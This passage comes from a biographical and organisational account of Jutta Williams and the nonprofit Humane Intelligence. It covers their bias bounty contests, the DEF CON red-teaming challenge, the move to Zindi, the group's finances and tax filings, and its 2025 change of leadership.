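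Humane Intelligence's *Bias Bounty* lists three later sets, with their dates and winners. In the second, held in autumn 2024 with the counterterrorism company Revontulet, entrants trained models to recognise disguised extremist propaganda. It had no beginner level because of the material. The third, held with the Indian Forest Service, was about choosing sites for planting trees and included an essay track. The fourth ran in October and November 2025 and dealt with how well video-conferencing software serves neurodivergent people. It had design and data tracks.

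Humane Intelligence originally announced ten themed programmes over about a year. It later described these four sets as its first ten challenges, apparently counting some levels and tracks separately.

By this time the nonprofit used "bias bounty" in a narrower sense than Twitter had. Humane Intelligence's *Our Programs and Services* explains how a bounty differs from red teaming by comparing both to testing a cookie. Anyone can do red teaming, which establishes that the cookie tastes bad. A bias bounty needs more skilled people, who work out that the baker took salt from a container labelled sugar. A bounty can use the results of a red-teaming event, as happened with the DEF CON data in 2024.

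### Who takes part and who benefits

A format that requires people to explain a fault favours those with technical training. Kucenko and colleagues looked at five bias bounty programmes and found that the winners mostly had quantitative backgrounds, even in contests open to everybody. A security professional won the Defense Department's bounty, which required no coding. Kucenko and colleagues considered Humane Intelligence's levels a step in the right direction.

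According to the winners' lists, six individuals or teams won something in more than one of the four sets, and one person won in three. This could mean that the bounties were building a community of practitioners, which was one of their aims, but it could also mean that few people entered. The essay and design tracks probably did more to widen entry than the beginner levels did, since some of the beginner tasks still involved analysing a dataset.

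Kucenko and colleagues also describe a workshop on bias bounties with queer participants, who worried that reporting a harm might expose their identity or make them look at abusive material. The workshop's researchers argued that bounties cannot work unless the affected communities own them. That claim is too strong, because Twitter's entrants found real faults in a contest that the company owned. The argument is stronger on the question of who chooses the system to test. Twitter offered a cropping tool that it was already withdrawing, and no outsider could have made it offer its timeline ranking instead.

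*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 people and observation of three public events to ask whether such events protect the public or use it as a resource. The 2023 DEF CON challenge did some of both. More than 2,000 people produced a dataset that companies can use to test their models, and only the winners received a prize. Many of the others had come to learn and presumably did. The MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI* reports two of the study's conclusions, that red teaming is more effective while a system is still in development and that it helps people understand the limits of AI tools. The 2023 challenge fits the second better, since the models already existed when the public tested them.

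### The move to Zindi

According to its *Insights*, Humane Intelligence announced on December 2, 2025, that it would move its bounties to Zindi, a data science platform with users in more than 185 countries. The nonprofit expected the move to cut costs, standardise the screening and scoring of entries, and bring in more people without advanced degrees.

Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) lists the first contest there as running from August 28 to October 31, 2026. Entrants would examine whether open maps of the United States have more gaps in the places most exposed to wildfire, heat and drought, where a missing road could delay an evacuation. Anyone could enter, in teams of up to four, and beginners could work on one of four prepared regions.

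Entrants estimated a coverage gap for each census tract, and Zindi ranked them by root mean squared error against the organisers' own figures:

RMSE = √[(1/*n*) Σ (estimate − reference)²]

Here *n* is the number of tracts, and a lower score is better. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the score more than several small ones. Each entry also received an automatic bias scorecard, which compared, for example, rural with urban tracts and tribal with non-tribal land. The scorecard did not affect the ranking.

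Automatic scoring largely solves the verification problem that had bothered Williams, because a computer applies the same formula to everyone and losing entrants can see their scores. But it rewards people for matching an answer that the organisers already have. An accurate entry still measures something important, since the gaps in the map may themselves cause unfairness. The top three places on the leaderboard shared $8,500. A separate $500 prize was for finding an important pattern that the automated scoring had missed, which is closest to what Twitter paid for in 2021.

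## Williams's part in running Humane Intelligence

Humane Intelligence began as a spare-time project. On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, Williams described Bias Buccaneers as "completely unfunded" and the work of "a bunch of volunteers". According to the group's own OECD entry, however, the founders were paying for the programme themselves and had received some seed funding for the first contest. The entry is probably more exact, since someone had to fund the $16,000 in prizes.

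The group said it would need secure computing, sponsors and dedicated staff around the world to succeed, and it had informal promises from companies and conferences for at least two more bounties in 2023. The entry lists Williams and Chowdhury as two of the founders. The nonprofit's tax return for 2024 does not list Ben Colman or Subho Majumdar, who also helped found the group, as directors or officers.

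### Why the founding year varies

Sources date the organisation to 2022, 2023 or 2024 because they count different events. Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones* starts in 2022, when the volunteers launched Bias Buccaneers. The tax returns give 2023, when the founders formed a Texas corporation called Bias Buccaneers Inc and began using Humane Intelligence as its trading name. Williams was referring to this step when she said that they created the nonprofit to hold the DEF CON challenge. *Humane Intelligence Inc*, an entry in an online charity directory, gives March 2024, the date of the organisation's tax-exemption ruling.

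The group also called itself a nonprofit before it legally was one, though nobody was making money from it. Its OECD entry, written while the 2022 contest was still running, describes Bias Buccaneers as the first nonprofit in its field.

According to the history page, the organisation officially changed its name in 2024, but it filed its original tax return for that year as Bias Buccaneers Inc in April 2025. Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax returns, has a copy of that return. In August 2025 the organisation filed an amended return as Humane Intelligence Inc and gave the legal change of name as one of the reasons.

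2022 is the most useful date for Williams's involvement, because the later dates mark changes in the legal status of a project she was already helping to run.

### Money and staff

The returns show that the organisation was small and that once it had money, it spent it quickly. The 2023 figures come from *Bias Buccaneers*, Cause IQ's summary of that year's return.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
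| Revenue | $600,000 | $474,314 |
| Expenses | $15,000 | $1,014,376 |
| Assets at year end | $651,418 | $111,976 |
| Employees | 0 | 0 |

The nonprofit's expenses of $15,000 were surprisingly low for a year in which it helped put on an event for more than 2,000 people. All of that money went on grants to others, so the accounts show no spending on the DEF CON challenge. Its partners most likely paid the bills directly. The 2023 accounts are therefore a poor measure of how much work Williams and the other organisers did that year.

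In 2024 the nonprofit spent more than twice what it raised and covered the gap with the $600,000 from the year before. It spent $777,123 on conferences and meetings, about 77% of its spending. Travel cost $90,745 and premises $72,967. It ended the year with $45,703 in cash, enough for just over two weeks at that rate of spending.

The return shows no salaries, although the nonprofit ran bounties and an event with a Singapore government agency that year and took on its first group of fellows. It spent only about $35,000 on accounting, management and other outside services. The large conference expense, which the return does not break down, may include some pay for contractors. The return lists all of the year's revenue as government grants but does not name an agency. I would not rely heavily on that label, because the return was carelessly prepared and misspells Williams's first name as "Juta".

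Chowdhury was both chair of the board and chief executive. The organisation reported having no written conflict-of-interest policy and no independent audit of its accounts. Small, young charities often lack both, but the missing policy matters more here because the nonprofit's partners included companies whose models it tested.

### Co-founder, chief operating officer and secretary

The evidence that Williams co-founded Humane Intelligence is good. The OECD entry counts both Williams and Chowdhury as founders, and Williams's title in December 2023 was co-founder and chief operating officer. The same Singapore conference listed Chowdhury as "Founder and Chief Executive Officer" in SCAI's *Rumman Chowdhury* (2023), which might suggest that Chowdhury founded the organisation alone and Williams joined later, but the OECD entry is earlier. The nonprofit's history page calls Chowdhury a "co-founder"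 but doesn't mention Williams or any other founder, an omission that seems to reflect how the organisation later described its founding.

According to her SCAI biography, Williams designed methods of structured public feedback, including bias bounties and red teaming by experts and the public. The clearest example is the DEF CON challenge, where she also did manual work. She recalled crawling under tables and running network cable, which she had not done for a long time, and said she sweated throughout.

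Debra Farber, the podcast's host, had volunteered at the event and helped manage the queues. She remembered that it was hard to get near Williams because so many participants wanted to tell her how much fun they'd had. Farber was a friendly witness who had gone to high school with Chowdhury, and she credited the whole team, but her first-hand account supports Williams's description of herself as a hands-on organiser.

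The 2024 return lists Williams as secretary, alongside Chowdhury and a third director, Chloe Autio. A secretary normally keeps a board's minutes and official records, while a chief operating officer runs the daily work. The return lists no chief operating officer. Williams may have given up that job by then, or she may have held both positions and the accountant recorded only one.

None of the three received any pay from the organisation. The returns also give two figures for average weekly hours, 40 and 5, but Siviq's version does not match them to the three names. The data therefore do not establish that Chowdhury worked 40 hours and Williams 5, though that would be a natural guess.

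It is unclear when Williams's service began or ended. Cause IQ's summary of the 2023 return names no officers. The 2024 return shows that she held office at some point that year, but these forms include people who left during the year, so it does not show that she stayed until December. The amended version raised the number of voting board members from two to three, citing the organisation's minutes. Both versions list the same three people, so it isn't clear whose status changed.

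### The side quest and the day job

Williams called Humane Intelligence "our side quest", meaning hers and Chowdhury's. She thought it might not remain one for long, because DEF CON had attracted so much interest that the organisation might get funding and start hiring. It did get funding, but had not started hiring by the end of 2024, according to the employee count on its tax return.

Her full-time work was in privacy. After Twitter she became head of privacy at Bolt, a one-click checkout company, where she worked with all the engineering and platform teams. The IAPP profile dates the move to December 2020, but she was working at Twitter in 2021. The year is probably a typing error for 2021, which would fit the other evidence, but no other biography gives a date to confirm it.

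Williams worked at Bolt for about a year at most, if the corrected start date is right. A GRC World Forums biography for a talk on November 30, 2022 lists Bolt among her career highlights and describes her as an independent consultant and the founder of BiasBounty.ai, which was the Bias Buccaneers' web address. GRC World Forums' *Independent Privacy/Responsible AI consultant*, for a talk the following January, calls her Bolt's former head of privacy. She was therefore probably consulting, rather than fitting the project around a full-time job, when the first Bias Buccaneers contest ended.

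By the time of the podcast, a few weeks after DEF CON in August 2023, Williams was head of privacy and assurance at Reddit. She ran the privacy programme, turning requirements into working systems and procedures, while a chief privacy officer in the legal department dealt with regulators and other outsiders. Williams said the other large technology companies where she had worked divided responsibility for privacy in a similar way.

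She thought putting privacy under the lawyers made it less transparent. In other industries, she said, the head of compliance usually comes from the main business, so an industrial company might appoint a safety engineer. Technology companies appoint lawyers because regulators' penalties are large and lawsuits are common. But a lawyer's job is to protect the company, and her training in healthcare had taught her that a compliance programme should be open to the public.

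She used Twitter as an example of how caution can hold a product back. Legal risk drove its privacy programme, and staff approved uses of data one at a time and deleted data aggressively, which got in the way of machine learning. She thought this was good for privacy but bad for innovation. This is in tension with her complaint about the lawyers, since strict deletion is one of the things a privacy programme is supposed to achieve. Her objection makes more sense as one about who decides, and whether they understand the product, than about how strict the rules are.

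Williams said Reddit was easier because it held less data about its users. Other social networks build profiles of individuals, but Reddit is organised around communities with a shared interest, so an advertiser selling tents could reach a camping forum without knowing much about its members. She saw the challenge as getting results comparable with those of companies that hold hundreds of facts about each person, and persuading advertisers that this was worth paying for. She was describing her current employer, so she was probably being generous, but the difference in business model is real and explains why she could spend more time building the programme and less repairing old practices.

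Williams's job at Reddit overlapped somewhat with her work on AI. Her team worked on Reddit's response to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, including how they place advertisements. She expected privacy teams to take on AI auditing under the law as well. The nonprofit, however, handled the public testing of models, and nothing she said about her Reddit job suggests that it included running bounties or red-teaming events.

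### The 2025 change of leadership

Chowdhury stepped down as chief executive of the nonprofit in 2025 and formed a separate company, also called Humane Intelligence. The history page does not give the month, but SCAI's *Rumman Chowdhury* (2025) still listed Chowdhury as chief executive on April 26, so the change probably came later, unless the biography was out of date.

The new company is a public benefit corporation, which can have shareholders and make a profit but has a public purpose written into its charter. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must keep any surplus for its mission. Tech Policy Press' *Rumman Chowdhury* describes the company's work as building infrastructure for evaluating generative AI. The nonprofit does similar work and shares the company's name, so the two are easy to confuse. The bounties that moved to Zindi belong to the nonprofit. No available biography gives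 Williams a role in the company.

Mala Kumar took over the nonprofit as interim executive director. Aspen Digital's *Mala Kumar* later lists her as executive director, without "interim". Kumar had managed the team behind the first AI safety benchmark at MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, and had earlier run GitHub's programme on technology for social good.

The nonprofit's description of itself has changed too. In 2023 it was dedicated to "engaging the public on societal impacts of AI models". Humane Intelligence's *You can help fix AI* now gives the aim as "breaking down barriers to AI deployment for social good". The emphasis has moved from public involvement to getting useful AI into service, which fits Kumar's background. However, a mission statement is weak evidence of what an organisation does day to day, and Humane Intelligence still runs evaluations.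 It was also openly looking for money to continue its bounties, its red-teaming events and the red-teaming web application it had launched in 2025.

### The latest evidence of Williams's position

Williams's current position is unclear. The last dated evidence is from the 2025 Global Privacy Summit of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), where she was on the programme for a session about cooperation between heads of security and heads of privacy. IAPP's *Speakers* describes her as a "Privacy & Security Expert", formerly of Facebook, Google and Twitter. Her entry mentions neither Reddit nor Humane Intelligence, although *Speakers* lists Theodora Skeadas as the nonprofit's chief of staff.

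Speakers often choose their own descriptions, and Williams may have picked the best-known names. But she would have had little reason to leave out Reddit if she were still running privacy there, so she had probably left the company by then. The omission of Humane Intelligence is weaker evidence that she had left it, because she could have kept an unpaid board seat without mentioning it. The list also shows that by 2025 she had the association's certificate in AI governance, which was still planned when she joked on the podcast, "Who doesn't want another cert?"
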